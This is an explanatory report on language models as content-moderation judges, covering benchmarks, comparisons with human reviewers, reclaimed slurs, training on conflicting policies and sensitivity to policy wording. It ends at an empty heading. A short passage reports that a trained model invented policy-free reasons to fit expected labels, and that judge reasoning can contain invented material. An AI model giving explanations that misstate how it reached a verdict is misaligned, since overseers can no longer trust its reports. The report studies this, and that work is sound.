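Gemma 4 and Qwen3.5 usually gave the same label. They disagreed, for example, on a post that read "Punching nazis should be as American as baseball and apple pie". Gemma labeled it a threat, citing the rule against inciting violence, while Qwen allowed it, citing the exemption for provocative political opinion. The policy contains both rules but doesn't specify which takes precedence.

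Two of the researchers independently reviewed such disagreements in the moderated set, judging whether Gemma, Qwen, both or neither had made the better decision. Their agreement was low, with a kappa of 0.27. Both had labelled thousands of posts under a shared set of rules, which suggests that many of the cases have no clear answer. However, low agreement was to be expected because, as with the disputed Reddit cases, the sample consists of posts that had already caused disagreement.

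Reviewer agreement also varied by label. When one model chose "sexual" and the other "porn", the reviewers preferred Gemma's decision 89% of the time. When one chose "rude" and the other "safe", the reviewers agreed on the better decision only 40% of the time. The first disagreement may not matter much to an operator, since the post gets an adult label either way, but the second affects whether the post gets a label at all.

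### Models and professional reviewers

ModerationBench compares models with its creators' judgment, while *AI vs. Human Moderators* (Levi, Levi and colleagues, 2025) compares them with professional moderators. The researchers work at Zefr, a brand safety company that helps advertisers keep their ads away from material they want to avoid. They used 1,500 videos from TikTok, YouTube, Facebook and Instagram, with 500 in each of three categories: drugs, alcohol and tobacco; death, injury and military conflict; and children's content. Professional reviewers marked 55% of the videos as risky. The models received the text, images and a transcript or the video itself, and answered yes-or-no questions such as whether the video features alcohol. A single "yes" marked the video as risky.

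| | Precision | Recall | F1 | Cost for all videos |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human reviewers | 0.98 | 0.97 | 0.98 | $974 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 0.84 | 0.98 | 0.91 | $56 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite | 0.87 | 0.95 | 0.91 | $28 |
| GPT-4o mini | 0.92 | 0.85 | 0.88 | $25 |
| GPT-4o | 0.94 | 0.83 | 0.87 | $419 |

The human reviewers clearly did better, but the comparison favours them. Their score came from a senior colleague who checked a sample of their reviews, and someone checking a finished answer is more likely to accept it than someone starting afresh. The reviewers' answers were also the labels for scoring the models, so a model that was right would have lost a point wherever a reviewer's mistake went unnoticed. In one case that the senior colleague did catch, a reviewer had missed that a video about a fictional serial killer belonged in the death category, while every model recognised that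 it did.

Other mistakes came from the models themselves. Gemini 2.0 Flash and a Llama model marked a lawn-care video titled "grass dealer" as drug-related. GPT-4o found only 64% of the videos in the death and conflict category, compared with 95% for Gemini 2.0 Flash. These models date from 2024 and early 2025, and newer ones may make fewer such errors.

F1 also depends on the mix of videos, so a score of 0.91 on this collection doesn't justify expecting 0.91 on a platform. Gemini 2.0 Flash's precision and recall imply that it wrongly flagged about 23% of the acceptable videos. At Bluesky's prevalence of 2.7%, only about one in nine flags from a judge with those error rates would be correct. The error rates might be lower on ordinary videos, as Gemini 3.5's were on ordinary posts.

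Levi and colleagues suggest using a model as a first filter and having people check what it flags. Gemini suits this approach because it has high recall and its low price leaves money for human review.

### Reclaimed slurs

The Bluesky reviewers had the most trouble with rudeness, where the same words can be an attack or a joke between friends. Slurs are an extreme case because members of a group sometimes *reclaim* a slur by using it among themselves to express pride or affection. A judge that mistakes this for an attack silences the people the rule is supposed to protect.

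In *Policy Over Purpose*, Chance and Chang (2026) tested eight models on 300 English posts, 100 for each of three slurs, which target Black people, gay people and women. At least five members of the affected community had labelled each post, and the researchers classed it as reclaimed or derogatory by majority view. Four of the models were general-purpose, including GPT-4o. The other four were moderation models, including Llama Guard 3 and WildGuard, which its developers designed to spot harmful requests to chatbots.

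Each model's overall agreement with the community majority fell between a kappa of −0.10 and 0.30. For the slur against Black people, almost every model scored below zero, and the best reached only 0.04. Labeling every post as reclaimed would have been right about 59% of the time. Only GPT-4o and OpenAI's moderation model beat that, and both needed extra definitions in the prompt. WildGuard flagged every reclaimed use as harmful. Moderation models as a group did no better or worse than general-purpose ones.

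Adding definitions of reclaimed and derogatory use improved F1 for four models and lowered it for two. The outputs of the other two, Llama Guard 3 and WildGuard, didn't vary with the prompt. When Chance and Chang added a line telling ShieldGemma, a Google guard model, that reclaimed language isn't a violation, its F1 rose from 0.45 to 0.64. They attribute this to a general drop in the model's scores, which fell by an average of 0.13 for reclaimed uses and 0.06 for derogatory ones. Because scores fell more for reclaimed uses, the line may have helped the model distinguish the two a little, but the lower scores for derogatory uses also made it more likely to miss real abuse.

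Part of the poor agreement comes from the study's design. The community members answered on the assumption that the author belonged to the group. Only the longer prompt included this assumption, so with the basic prompt the models lacked a fact that can decide the answer. The researchers also had to convert some outputs, counting any "unsafe" verdict from Llama Guard as "derogatory". That is reasonable for measuring which posts would get blocked, but Llama Guard was not given the question that the people answered. Most of the models were also small or about two years old.

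Even so, a platform often has the same problem as the models in the basic test, since it may have no reliable information about who wrote a post. A more detailed definition can't provide this information. The operator has to decide what the judge should do when it is missing, or send such posts to people who have more context.

### Languages other than English

There is much less evidence about other languages. About two thirds of the Zefr videos are in languages other than English, mainly Arabic, Spanish, Japanese, Portuguese and German. Levi and colleagues write that the models generally did worse on these videos, but give no scores by language. Their example is a Japanese video about caffeine addiction, which every model marked as about drugs, alcohol or tobacco. The word "addiction" might have misled the models in English too, so this example alone doesn't show that the language caused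 the mistake. The researchers released the dataset, so others could calculate the difference in accuracy between English and other languages.

Meta said in March 2026 that its newer AI systems work in languages spoken by 98% of people online, up from about 80 languages for its earlier systems, and can adapt to regional code words and slang. Meta gave no accuracy figures by language, so its coverage claim doesn't show how often the systems reach the right verdict in each one. An operator whose users write in Portuguese would need a labelled Portuguese sample to measure accuracy, since an English score is a weak guide.

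### Meta's figures and its employees' accounts

Outsiders could measure Bluesky's system because of its openness, but for Facebook and Instagram the public mostly depends on what Meta reports. In November 2026, Meta gave the *Guardian* the figures mentioned earlier, 13% fewer mistakes than human reviewers and 10% more violations found, and described them as averages from its latest tests.

Employees, however, told the newspaper that the AI systems struggle with nuance, particularly outside English, and often take down posts that should stay up, according to Harrison Dupré (2026) in *Meta’s Content Moderation Said to Be Severely Broken*. One called the situation "a mess", and another said it had become much harder to reach anyone who could fix a mistake. Heer (2026), in *Meta Insiders Concerned Over A.I. Content Moderation Push*, quotes the *Guardian*'s reporter, Aisha Down, on mass layoffs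 that badly affected the staff who review content.

Both accounts can be true. Results can improve by 13% on average and still get worse in particular languages or on difficult posts, and staff are most likely to hear about those cases. Even if there are fewer wrong removals, they can do more harm than before when fewer people are available to reverse them. The employees' accounts are anonymous and don't include error rates, so they can't show how common the problems are.

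Meta has published little about how it measured the improvement. In *Transforming content enforcement with AI* (2026), Meta says it compares a system's decisions with those of its most experienced reviewers and deploys the system only once it consistently beats current methods. Meta gives no sample sizes there and doesn't say whether those reviewers see the system's answer first. The Decoder's *Meta employees warn AI moderation rollout is too fast*, drawing on the *Financial Times*, reports that the tests behind the 13% and 10% figures have taken place since March, and that Meta wants language models to handle more than 90% of human review requests for some types of content by the end of the year.

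The size of the improvement depends on what counts as a mistake. Suppose a mistake is a wrong removal, and human reviewers remove 910 violating posts and 90 acceptable ones. With 10% more violations found and 13% fewer mistakes, the new system would remove 1,001 violating posts and about 78 acceptable ones. Its precision would be about 93%, a modest gain over the reviewers' 91%. Meta's March announcement had featured a much larger gain for adult sexual solicitation. In early tests in that category, the system found twice as many violations as review teams did and cut the rate of mistakes by more than 60%. The later average suggests that this category was unusually favourable.

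The 91% in that example is Meta's figure for Facebook at the end of June 2026, when the figure for Instagram was 92% (*Community Standards Enforcement Report*, 2026). Both cover all removals, whether people or automated systems made the decision, so they don't measure the language models' accuracy. Meta's *Integrity Reports, Third Quarter 2025* (2025) reported that precision was more than 90% on Facebook and more than 87% on Instagram, and that Meta wrongly removed less than 0.1% of everything posted. The two platforms carried hundreds of billions of posts and other items that quarter. A rate of 0.1% would mean 100 million wrong removals for every 100 billion items.

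None of these figures covers missed violations. For those, Meta estimates prevalence. It reports that the prevalence of nudity and sexual activity on Facebook fell from 0.10–0.11% at the end of 2025 to 0.07–0.08% in the second quarter of 2026, and it credits language models with closing gaps in enforcement. But in March, Meta announced in its *Integrity Reports, H1 2026* (2026) that it was also starting to use AI to measure prevalence, and that its next reports would reflect this. Some of the fall could therefore come from the change in measurement. Meta attributed an apparent rise in nudity on Instagram in late 2025 to a similar change, better training for the human reviewers who label its samples.

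## Whether models apply the rules they are given

A model can judge ordinary posts well while making little use of the policy. Most platforms forbid threats, slurs and pornography, and a general-purpose model has already learned that people object to these things. If it flagged whatever seemed harmful, its decisions would match most platforms' rules most of the time. It would make mistakes where a platform's rules differ from the usual ones, and those differences are the main reason to give a model a written policy.

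### The same text under opposite rules

One way to catch such a judge is to give it the same text under two rules that require opposite verdicts. Suppose the asthma forum also forbids insulting other members, and someone posts:

> Three spare inhalers for sale, no prescription needed. Thanks, everyone!

The post breaks the rule on medicines but doesn't insult anyone. A judge that relies on a general sense of harm may well flag it under both rules.

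A pair of verdicts counts as correct only if both are right. A judge that ignores the rule scores zero on pairs that require opposite verdicts, while one that tosses a coin for each verdict scores 25%. The test also needs pairs that require the same verdict, because a judge could wrongly change its answer whenever the rule changes.

### Wording, intent and instructions

Zhang and colleagues ran this test in September 2026 with three criteria, which they based mainly on OpenAI's moderation guidelines:

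- Appearance: a text is unsafe if sensitive expressions in it are explicit, repeated, severe or dominant. Mild or passing ones are allowed.
- Intention: a text is unsafe if its author personally expresses, endorses or encourages harmful behaviour.
- Demonstration: a text is unsafe if it gives practical guidance for harmful behaviour. Merely asking for guidance is allowed.

The researchers gave each model one criterion at a time. The texts came from four public datasets: Civil Comments (online comments), X-Sensitive (social media posts), OpenAI's moderation dataset, and ToxicChat (conversations between users and a chatbot). GPT-5.2 and Gemini 2.5 Pro had recall between 0.92 and 0.99 when judged by the datasets' original labels, which combine several kinds of harm. But their recall for the intention criterion on Civil Comments was only 0.33 and 0.25, respectively. Their accuracy still exceeded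 90% because few comments violated that criterion.

The models had the most trouble telling intention from demonstration. The table below shows the share of pairs each model got right, first when the two criteria required opposite verdicts and then, after the slash, when they required the same verdict.

| | Civil Comments | X-Sensitive | OpenAI's dataset | ToxicChat |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 29% / 99% | 39% / 98% | 53% / 85% | 17% / 59% |
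| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 25% / 99% | 34% / 98% | 47% / 91% | 7% / 24% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 28% / 99% | 22% / 94% | 38% / 83% | 6% / 43% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 31% / 74% | 29% / 65% | 24% / 71% | 15% / 56% |

A judge that never flagged anything would do about as well as the models that scored 99% on Civil Comments, because most of those comments violate neither criterion.

Models can score low on opposite pairs for different reasons. On Civil Comments, Gemini found 25% of the intention violations and got 25% of the opposite pairs right, so it probably failed by marking hostile comments as safe under both criteria. Llama found 62% of the intention violations but got only 28% of the pairs right, so it must often have flagged hostile comments correctly for intention and then wrongly for instructions they didn't contain. In one ToxicChat example, a user asks "how do I kill a person and get away with it?" The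 question shows harmful intent but gives no instructions, and Llama labeled it unsafe under both criteria.

Under the appearance criterion, the models mostly erred by flagging too much. GPT-5.2 found 94% of the violations in Civil Comments, but its accuracy was 63% because it also flagged many acceptable comments. The models often flagged mild, joking or quoted language. At least one model flagged a complaint about the film *Fast and Furious 9* that contained a single mild swear word, which the criterion allows.

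### Where those labels came from

No dataset had separate labels for the three criteria, so Zhang and colleagues had GPT-4.1 score each text from 0 to 10 on six features, without seeing the criteria. They then used formulas to turn the scores into labels. For example, a text violates the intention criterion if it scores above 3 for both harmful themes and the author's approval, and its approval score is more than 2 points higher than its score for the author's distance from the subject.

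Some of these labels are debatable. One commenter complains about Somali refugees in Canada and asks why anyone would want more of them. GPT-4.1 gave the comment 8 for harmful themes, 4 for approval and 0 for distance, so the formula marks it as a violation. But the criterion in the models' prompt covers encouraging or endorsing "real-world sensitive behaviours". A careful reader could find the comment hostile and still conclude that it doesn't endorse any such behaviour. A model that passed it may have followed the wording of the rule more closely than the formula does.

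Five people with research backgrounds in language processing checked 200 texts, chosen to include many opposite pairs. Excluding ties and texts that most of them marked as uncertain, their majority view matched the labels 82% of the time for appearance, 84% for intention and 98% for demonstration. Any two of them agreed 70%, 71% and 83% of the time, respectively.

These disagreements are too small to explain the models' scores. On average, an individual annotator matched the labels 80% of the time for intention and 92% for demonstration. If the mismatches were independent, that person would get about 74% of pairs right (0.80 × 0.92), compared with 53% for the best result in the table. But the annotators' guidelines contained worked examples and spelled out how the criteria differ, while each model's prompt had only a few sentences. Some of the gap could come from the annotators having better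 instructions.

### A whole policy at once

Real policies contain many rules, and some rules change the effect of others. *SafePyramid* (Zhang, He and colleagues, June 2026) is a benchmark that tests judges on complete policies. Most of the team works at ByteDance, the company behind TikTok. The benchmark has 1,000 conversations between users and chatbots on subjects such as fraud, privacy and defamation. Each conversation comes with three policies of increasing difficulty, 3,000 in all, and the judge has to list every rule the chatbot broke.

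In one conversation, the founder of a startup wants to store voice recordings from people's homes without asking for consent each time. The chatbot helps but adds disclaimers. The easiest policy has 17 rules that the judge can check separately. One forbids suggesting database fields for recordings to someone who wants to avoid consent checks. The chatbot suggests several fields, so it breaks that rule. Another rule requires any code example to come with advice to consult a professional, which the chatbot gives. Eight rules are distractors about things that never happen in the conversation, such as scraping recordings from websites.

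The middle policy adds exceptions and conditions. The founder mentions that a boss is pushing for the project, which triggers an exception that lets the chatbot suggest database fields as long as it warns that the boss's claim of authority needs legal verification. The founder also mentions a tight deadline, which triggers a stricter condition on code. The chatbot must now warn about legal penalties as well as recommend a professional. It doesn't give the warning about penalties, so it breaks a rule that it followed under the easiest policy.

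The hardest policy expresses similar requirements through an invented regulatory system. The boss's supposed exemption puts the conversation into "Contested Standing". This term exists only in the policy, so the judge has to rely on the supplied definitions rather than on what it learned about privacy law in training.

The table gives the share of cases in which a model listed exactly the broken rules.

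| | Separate rules | Exceptions and conditions | Invented system |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average rules per policy | 16.1 | 28.7 | 33.0 |
| Average rules broken | 5.5 | 6.3 | 6.8 |
| GPT-5.5 | 54.0% | 35.3% | 12.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 58.1% | 30.4% | 13.7% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 41.0% | 30.2% | 13.1% |
| Grok 4.3 | 52.7% | 19.3% | 3.5% |
| gpt-oss-safeguard-120b | 38.6% | 2.0% | 0.2% |

The researchers call GPT-5.5 the best model overall because it leads on a score that gives credit for near misses. Claude Opus 4.7 leads on exact lists at the easiest and hardest levels. The scores exclude cases that a model refused to judge, which were 7.9% of the total for GPT-5.5 and 5.1% for Claude, and a live system would need another way to handle them. All these models date from the first half of 2026 or earlier, and newer ones may do better.

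### Accuracy on each rule

A single mistake anywhere in the list makes the whole case wrong, so a judge can score 54% while getting most individual rules right. If it gets each rule right with probability q, and its mistakes are independent, it gets all n rules right with probability qⁿ. For GPT-5.5 at the easiest level, q¹⁶·¹ = 0.54, so q is about 0.96.

The researchers also report a measure that doesn't assume independence. It is the number of rules a model wrongly listed or left out, divided by the number of rules that appear in either its list or the correct one. For GPT-5.5 at the easiest level, this is 10.3%. With 5.5 broken rules per case, that is roughly 0.6 mistakes per policy, or again about 96% of rules judged correctly. A judge that listed no broken rules would get about 66% right.

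The researchers attribute the drop from 54.0% to 35.3% to the difficulty of exceptions and conditions, but a longer list of rules could account for most of it. By the same arithmetic, 35.3% over 28.7 rules also works out at about 96% per rule. Exceptions probably do add some difficulty, because the longer list includes about seven conditions per policy that modify other rules and shouldn't appear in the answer, and these should be easy to leave out once a model understands the format. At the hardest level, accuracy per rule falls to between 92% and 94%, which length can't explain, and GPT-5.5 makes about 2.5 mistakes per policy.

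Mistakes in the labels also lower exact-match scores. Language models wrote the conversations and policies, and three other models decided each label by majority vote. Human experts reviewed random samples, agreed with the models more than 90% of the time, and removed the cases they disputed. If 2% of the remaining labels were wrong, a perfect judge would match the full list of labels in about 72% of the easiest cases and 51% of the hardest.

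Someone might dispute one label in the startup conversation. The chatbot tells the founder that "Authority claims like that need verification" before suggesting the database fields. This is still labeled a violation, presumably because the rule requires a warning about legal verification before the founder goes ahead. That reading is defensible, but a judge that accepted the chatbot's warning as sufficient would get the whole case wrong. The benchmark has no human score, so nobody knows how often trained policy staff would produce the same lists.

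### Typical mistakes and the effect of more reasoning

At the easiest level, models rarely had trouble with the distractors. Most of their mistakes were on rules relevant to the conversation, often because they matched a phrase without checking who said it or whether the speaker was rejecting it. GPT-5.5 sometimes treated a claim as the chatbot's own when the chatbot had denied it or attributed it to someone else. This resembles the over-flagging of quoted language in the study of separate criteria.

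Exceptions caused most of the mistakes at the middle level. Models applied an exception when a phrase resembled its trigger, even though other details ruled the exception out. In the startup example, one exception applies only if a senior engineer has ordered the work and the founder supplies an authorisation number. The founder cites a lead engineer but never gives a number, yet a hasty judge could still suspend the rule on code.

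With the invented system, models more often confused conditions with the rules they modify. GPT-5.5 handled one type of condition correctly at the middle level but listed those conditions as broken rules when the policy used unfamiliar terms for them.

More reasoning helped with the harder policies. Moving GPT-5.5 from its low reasoning setting to its highest barely changed its looser score at the easiest level, but raised it by 5.5 points at the middle level and 14.5 points at the hardest. Paying for long reasoning may therefore help an operator much more if its policy is full of definitions and exceptions than if its rules are short and independent.

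### Training on conflicting policies

A developer can make it hard for a model to succeed without reading the policy by training it on the same texts under policies that contradict one another. Chakrabarti and colleagues trained CoPE this way. For each of seven areas of harm, such as hate speech or drug sales, they wrote a moderate policy and four variations, from very permissive to very strict. In some areas they made three to five further versions of each policy, for example by removing one group from the list that a hate-speech policy protects. This produced about 15 to 25 policies per area, each with its own labels for the same texts.

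For the asthma forum, such training would include the inhaler advertisement twice. It would be labelled "violates" under a rule that bans offers of medicine and, if the inhalers were unopened, "does not violate" under a rule that lets members sell unopened medicines. A model that had learned only that selling medicine is bad would get the second example wrong, so it has to use the rule to do well on both.

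CoPE has 9 billion parameters, returns a single 0 or 1, and takes less than 200 milliseconds per text on an A100, a data-centre chip. The team tested it on texts and policy variations that were not in its training data. An answer was correct if it matched the text's label under the given policy.

| | CoPE F1 | GPT-4o F1 |
|---|---|---|
| Hate speech | 0.91 | 0.87 |
| Toxic speech | 0.90 | 0.75 |
| Sexual content | 0.89 | 0.82 |
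| Self-harm | 0.88 | 0.88 |
| Harassment | 0.73 | 0.30 |
| Hate speech (Ethos, a public dataset) | 0.84 | 0.84 |

These results come from CoPE's developers, and all but the last row use their own test data, with policies in the same format as the policies CoPE was trained on. That gives CoPE an advantage over GPT-4o, which is also an old model by now. GPT-4o scored low on harassment because it missed 83% of the violations, although everything it flagged was a violation. The two models tied on the public dataset, but CoPE is far cheaper to run and, by its developers' estimate, about 1% of the size of a frontier model.

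Chakrabarti and colleagues deliberately excluded rules that require guessing an author's intentions from CoPE's training. CoPE's results therefore provide little evidence about rules like the intention criterion, the kind that GPT-5.2 and Gemini did worst on.

Feng and colleagues applied a similar idea to AI agents, which can send messages or change files as well as talk. To make training examples for AdaGuard, they took records of what agents had done and changed only the policy or only a fact in the record, such as whether the agent had authorisation or whether an attempted action succeeded. An agent that tries and fails to delete a file has broken a rule against attempting deletion, but not a rule against deleting. In other examples, they shuffled or renamed the rules so that the model couldn't learn that "rule 3" always means the same thing.

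### Learning from moderation labels

Liu and colleagues at Meta used reinforcement learning to train models on three moderation tasks from the company's products, with expert labels as the standard. In this method, a model produces several answers to each example, and training makes the better-scoring ones more likely. A model trained this way on a few hundred examples often matched or beat one trained by imitation on tens of thousands. Expert labels take Meta months to collect, so needing fewer of them could make a new or changed policy much quicker to enforce.

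The choice of training examples also mattered. For one task, the researchers ran an untrained model six times on each of 677 examples and found 61 on which its answers varied. Training on those 61 gave an F1 of 0.88, compared with 0.87 for the full set. Training on 566 examples that the model always got right gave only 0.79. Labeling texts on which a model's answers vary therefore seems like a good use of a small budget for expert labels.

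Rewarding only correct labels made explanations collapse, so the team added a reward for reasoning of a suitable length and another based on a rubric, which checked whether the reasoning followed the instructions and applied the policy's criteria. With both additions, an 8-billion-parameter Qwen model's F1 rose from 0.49 to 0.61 on one task, although the confidence intervals overlap. These scores are much lower than the 0.88 in the selection experiment, which used the same base model and a task with the same name, so scores are comparable only within each experiment.

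A good explanation doesn't prove that a model used the policy. In one study, a model trained by imitation and then by reinforcement learning kept writing tidy, plausible reasoning, but it increasingly invented reasons to fit the expected label, some with no basis in the policy. Because readers might find such explanations convincing, a better test is to change the rule and check the model's verdicts.

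A model that reasons is also slower than one that outputs only a 0 or 1. On one task, averaging over four answers raised recall at 90% precision by 0.05, at roughly four times the cost of a single answer. Using more than four answers brought no consistent improvement.

### Reasoning from the supplied policy

OpenAI made gpt-oss-safeguard by further training its open gpt-oss models to reason from a policy to a label. OpenAI's *Technical Report* (2025) gives results on an internal test that counts a verdict as correct only if it is right under every supplied policy. The extra training raised the score of the larger model, which has 120 billion parameters, from 32.5% to 46.3%. The much larger gpt-5-thinking scored 43.2%, and OpenAI's internal Safety Reasoner scored 52.2%.

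Like the SafePyramid scores, these understate how accurately models judge each policy. If mistakes were independent, a score of 46.3% would mean about 77% accuracy per policy with three policies per text, and about 86% with five.

The order changed slightly on public datasets. The 120-billion-parameter model had an F1 of 0.829 on OpenAI's 2022 moderation dataset, ahead of gpt-5-thinking at 0.798, but on ToxicChat it scored 0.793, below gpt-5-thinking's 0.810. OpenAI's prompt for ToxicChat was a short adaptation of its own policies, but other people had labelled the data under their own definitions, so a model could lose points by following the prompt faithfully.

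These are all OpenAI's own tests. In ByteDance's SafePyramid test, the same model's exact-match score fell from 38.6% to 2.0% when the rules had exceptions and conditions, a much larger drop than GPT-5.5's. The model did far better when the researchers asked about one rule at a time, so much of the problem seems to be combining rules.

Operators can read the model's reasoning, which helps when a verdict looks strange. But OpenAI warns that the reasoning can contain invented material, including language that doesn't reflect the policy the model was given. Such reasoning is slow, so the company sometimes runs its own Safety Reasoner in the background to avoid making users wait.

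### Models that return only a label and a probability

*Decision models*, another kind of judge, appeared in 2026. They read a policy and a text as a language model does, but return a choice, a probability or a score without writing anything out. This makes them faster than judges that write out their reasoning, and operators can set a threshold on the probability. Two examples are Jev, a commercial model, and Laya, an open one.

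Outside researchers Mazzoni and Failla tested Jev and Laya on PluRule, a set of paired Reddit comments from the same discussions. One comment in each pair breaks a specific community rule and the other breaks none. The judge has to name the broken rule or answer that no rule is broken, so a judge that never flags anything scores 50%. Given all of a community's written rules, Jev scored 48.4% and Laya 35.8%. The task is hard for reasoning models too, since GPT-5.2 scored 55.0% on PluRule in earlier work when given only the comment and the rules.

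Jev did better when it was also given the five most similar past decisions from the same community. Its score rose to 53.6% on the test set, and from 52.7% to 65.1% on a larger collection from six busy communities. Laya improved little on the test set and got slightly worse on the larger collection.

An experiment with Facebook's hate-speech policy, which has 41 categories, suggests that Jev was relying mainly on those examples. With written rules alone, Jev recognised 98% of the violations but chose exactly the right answer for only 29.4% of texts. With five similar past decisions instead of the rules, it chose the right answer 50.9% of the time, and adding the written rules for the categories in those examples left the score at 50.8%. When the category names were replaced with meaningless codes, the score was 52.5%. Relying on past decisions may be fine for a platform with plenty of consistent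 ones, but if the platform changes a rule, decisions made under the old rule will be misleading.

Mazzoni and Failla shortened the inputs in these comparisons to fit Laya's smaller capacity, so Jev may have received less of the policy than it could process. Past decisions also produced a large gain in their experiments with the full inputs.

Jev's stated confidence was useful for deciding which cases to send to people, but more so on some tasks than others. On the Bluesky posts from ModerationBench, where Jev was given similar past decisions and no written policy, its stated confidence was at least 80% for 72% of posts, and it was correct on 94% of those. On the PluRule test set, its confidence was that high for 41% of comments, and it was correct on only 68% of those. An operator who chose a threshold using the Bluesky posts and reused it on PluRule would automate many wrong decisions.

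### How scores depend on the benchmark

The choice of benchmark can change which of two judges ranks higher. Hoover and colleagues built DynaBench to train and test DynaGuard, a family of models that apply arbitrary rules to chatbot conversations. They wrote about 500 rules by hand, expanded them to 5,000 with help from language models, and combined them into 40,000 policies. GPT-4o labeled the training conversations by checking each one against a single rule at a time, because models are most accurate that way. DynaGuard must judge each conversation against the whole policy at once. On 743 of the harder training examples, GPT-4o's labels agreed with those of human annotators at a kappa of 0.85. Humans were more involved in creating the separate test set of 543 conversations, which uses none of the training rules.

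Many of DynaBench's rules have nothing to do with harm, such as a limit of three sentences per reply. SafePyramid, which aims to test safety policies, criticises DynaBench for this. But such rules are useful for testing whether a judge reads its policy, because a general sense of harm would not lead a model to object to a fourth sentence. Llama Guard 3 had an F1 of only 0.13 on DynaBench.

Feng and colleagues tested several models on DynaBench and on their own test set, AdaptiveSafety, which contains 1,000 examples, mostly from AI agents. About half the examples in each test set violate the policy, so guessing would get about 50% of the yes/no answers right. The exact score requires a model to list all the broken rules, which their version of DynaGuard doesn't do.

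| | AdaptiveSafety, yes/no | AdaptiveSafety, exact | DynaBench, yes/no | DynaBench, exact |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AdaGuard 8B | 89.5% | 77.1% | 76.8% | 70.7% |
| AdaGuard 0.6B | 82.6% | 68.1% | 51.4% | 44.9% |
| DynaGuard 8B | 64.1% | – | 80.1% | – |
| GPT-5.2 | 76.1% | 52.7% | 83.1% | 82.9% |
| Jev | 82.4% | 57.6% | 83.6% | 80.9% |

AdaGuard scores 25 points higher than DynaGuard on AdaptiveSafety and 3 points lower on DynaBench, so each model does better on the test its own developers designed. The smallest AdaGuard scores 83% on AdaptiveSafety, where the examples are like those it trained on, but does no better than guessing on DynaBench. Its AdaptiveSafety score therefore doesn't show that it can follow whatever policy it receives.

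GPT-5.2 tended to be too strict on AdaptiveSafety and too lenient on DynaBench. Its published precision and recall imply that it wrongly flagged about 42% of the compliant examples on AdaptiveSafety and 9% on DynaBench. It missed 6% of violations on AdaptiveSafety and 25% on DynaBench. An operator couldn't tell from either result alone whether the model would be too strict or too lenient on a new policy.

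Jev's results also vary. It has the highest yes/no accuracy on DynaBench, but on Reddit's community rules it did worse than a judge that never flags anything. The tasks differ in many ways, but one likely reason is that DynaBench's creators removed ambiguous rules, while Reddit's moderators often write short rules and rely on shared customs to fill them in. Laya scored about 50% on both of Feng and colleagues' tests, but its software cut off part of the input in every AdaptiveSafety example and most DynaBench ones, so those scores are weak evidence of how well the model would do with the full text.

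Policy length also affects the two kinds of benchmark differently. A judge that was 96% accurate on each rule and made independent mistakes would get a 50-rule policy completely right only 13% of the time. On AdaptiveSafety's policies of 51 to 100 rules, AdaGuard 8B got the complete list right in 77% of cases. Feng and colleagues had lengthened some policies by adding relevant rules that the agent hadn't broken, and AdaGuard had seen similar additions in training. A long policy is probably much easier to apply when most of its rules clearly don't affect the case than when a third of them are broken or several change what the others mean, as in SafePyramid.

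## How the wording of the policy changes the verdict

Someone who edits a policy may want to make it clearer or change how strict it is. If the asthma forum's owner rewrites the ban on offering medicines as "Offering prescription medicines to other members is prohibited", no verdict should change. If the new version is "Members should avoid offers of prescription medicine that are clearly likely to cause harm", some posts that broke the old rule should now pass, and every post that passed before should still pass.

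Weng and colleagues tested judges on both kinds of edit. The texts were records of AI agents' actions, such as sharing a user's data or publishing a blog post, so the effects on ordinary forum posts could be larger or smaller.

### Rewrites that keep the meaning

The original policy listed six kinds of unsafe behaviour, including helping with illegal activity and sharing data without authorisation. A language model rewrote it in three ways that should have preserved its meaning. It changed the sentence structure, replaced words with synonyms ("is prohibited from" for "must not"), or moved an exception from the middle of a clause to the front.

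Three annotators compared the rewrites with the original on six points: how strongly the policy forbids something, what it covers, its exceptions, who has to justify an action, what to assume when the facts are unclear, and how much risk counts as a violation. A rewrite passed only if all three annotators found all six points unchanged. About 97% passed the first time, and the researchers regenerated the others until they passed.

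A judge's *excess flips* are the share of its verdicts that change after a rewrite of the policy, minus its rerun noise, which is how often its verdicts differ across three runs with the original policy. Subtracting the noise can change which judge looks more stable. After the exception was moved within the policy, GPT-5.4 mini changed about 9.5% of its verdicts and Claude Haiku 4.5 changed about 7.1%. But rerun noise was 6.8% for GPT-5.4 mini and 0.7% for Claude Haiku. That leaves excess flips of 2.7% for GPT-5.4 mini and 6.4% for Claude Haiku, so the exception's position affected Claude Haiku more.

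| | Rerun noise | Excess flips: sentence structure | Excess flips: synonyms | Excess flips: exception moved | All flips: strict to lenient |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 mini | 6.8% | 1.3% | −0.6% | 2.7% | 61.5% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.7% | 3.5% | 1.1% | 6.4% | 32.0% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 5.0% | 1.2% | 0.6% | 9.1% | 70.5% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 1.1% | 10.4% | 5.8% | 6.6% | 35.0% |
| GPT-5.6-sol | 6.3% | 0.0% | −1.5% | −0.8% | 59.0% |

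Four of the five models are small, cheap ones of the kind that developers often use as judges. The fifth, GPT-5.6-sol, was the flagship of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 family, and it showed no excess flips. The study could have missed a small effect, though, because it takes the majority of the three original runs as the judge's usual verdict. A majority verdict varies less than a single run, so subtracting the disagreement between single runs may remove slightly too much.

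Moving the exception had the largest effect on Claude Haiku and DeepSeek. DeepSeek's 9.1% has a wide 95% confidence interval, from 3.2% to 14.6%. But when the researchers repeated the test, they got 9.5% for DeepSeek and 5.7% for Claude Haiku. Gemini's 10.4% for sentence structure, the highest rate of excess flips in the table, fell to 2.1% in the repeat. Google may have updated the model in between. The evidence about exceptions is therefore stronger than the evidence about sentence structure.

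One record shows how putting an exception first in a policy can change a model's verdict. An agent had republished copyrighted public-health material, which human annotators labelled safe under both a strict and a lenient standard. Given the original policy, DeepSeek also called the record safe in all three runs. When the exception for authorised sharing came first, it called the record unsafe, on the grounds that the agent hadn't checked whether it was authorised to reuse the material. Its verdict also changed when words in the policy were replaced with synonyms.

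Some of these flips may be reasonable, because the rewrites may not mean exactly the same thing as the original. In the paper's worked example, the original clause says an agent "must not share private information without verified authorization", and the synonym version refers to "confirmed consent". These can differ, since a hospital manager can authorise sharing a patient's records without the patient's consent. The version with the exception moved also explicitly allows authorised sharing, while the original only forbids unauthorised sharing. If the annotators let similar differences through in other rewrites, the excess flips overstate how much judges react to wording alone.

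### From strict to lenient

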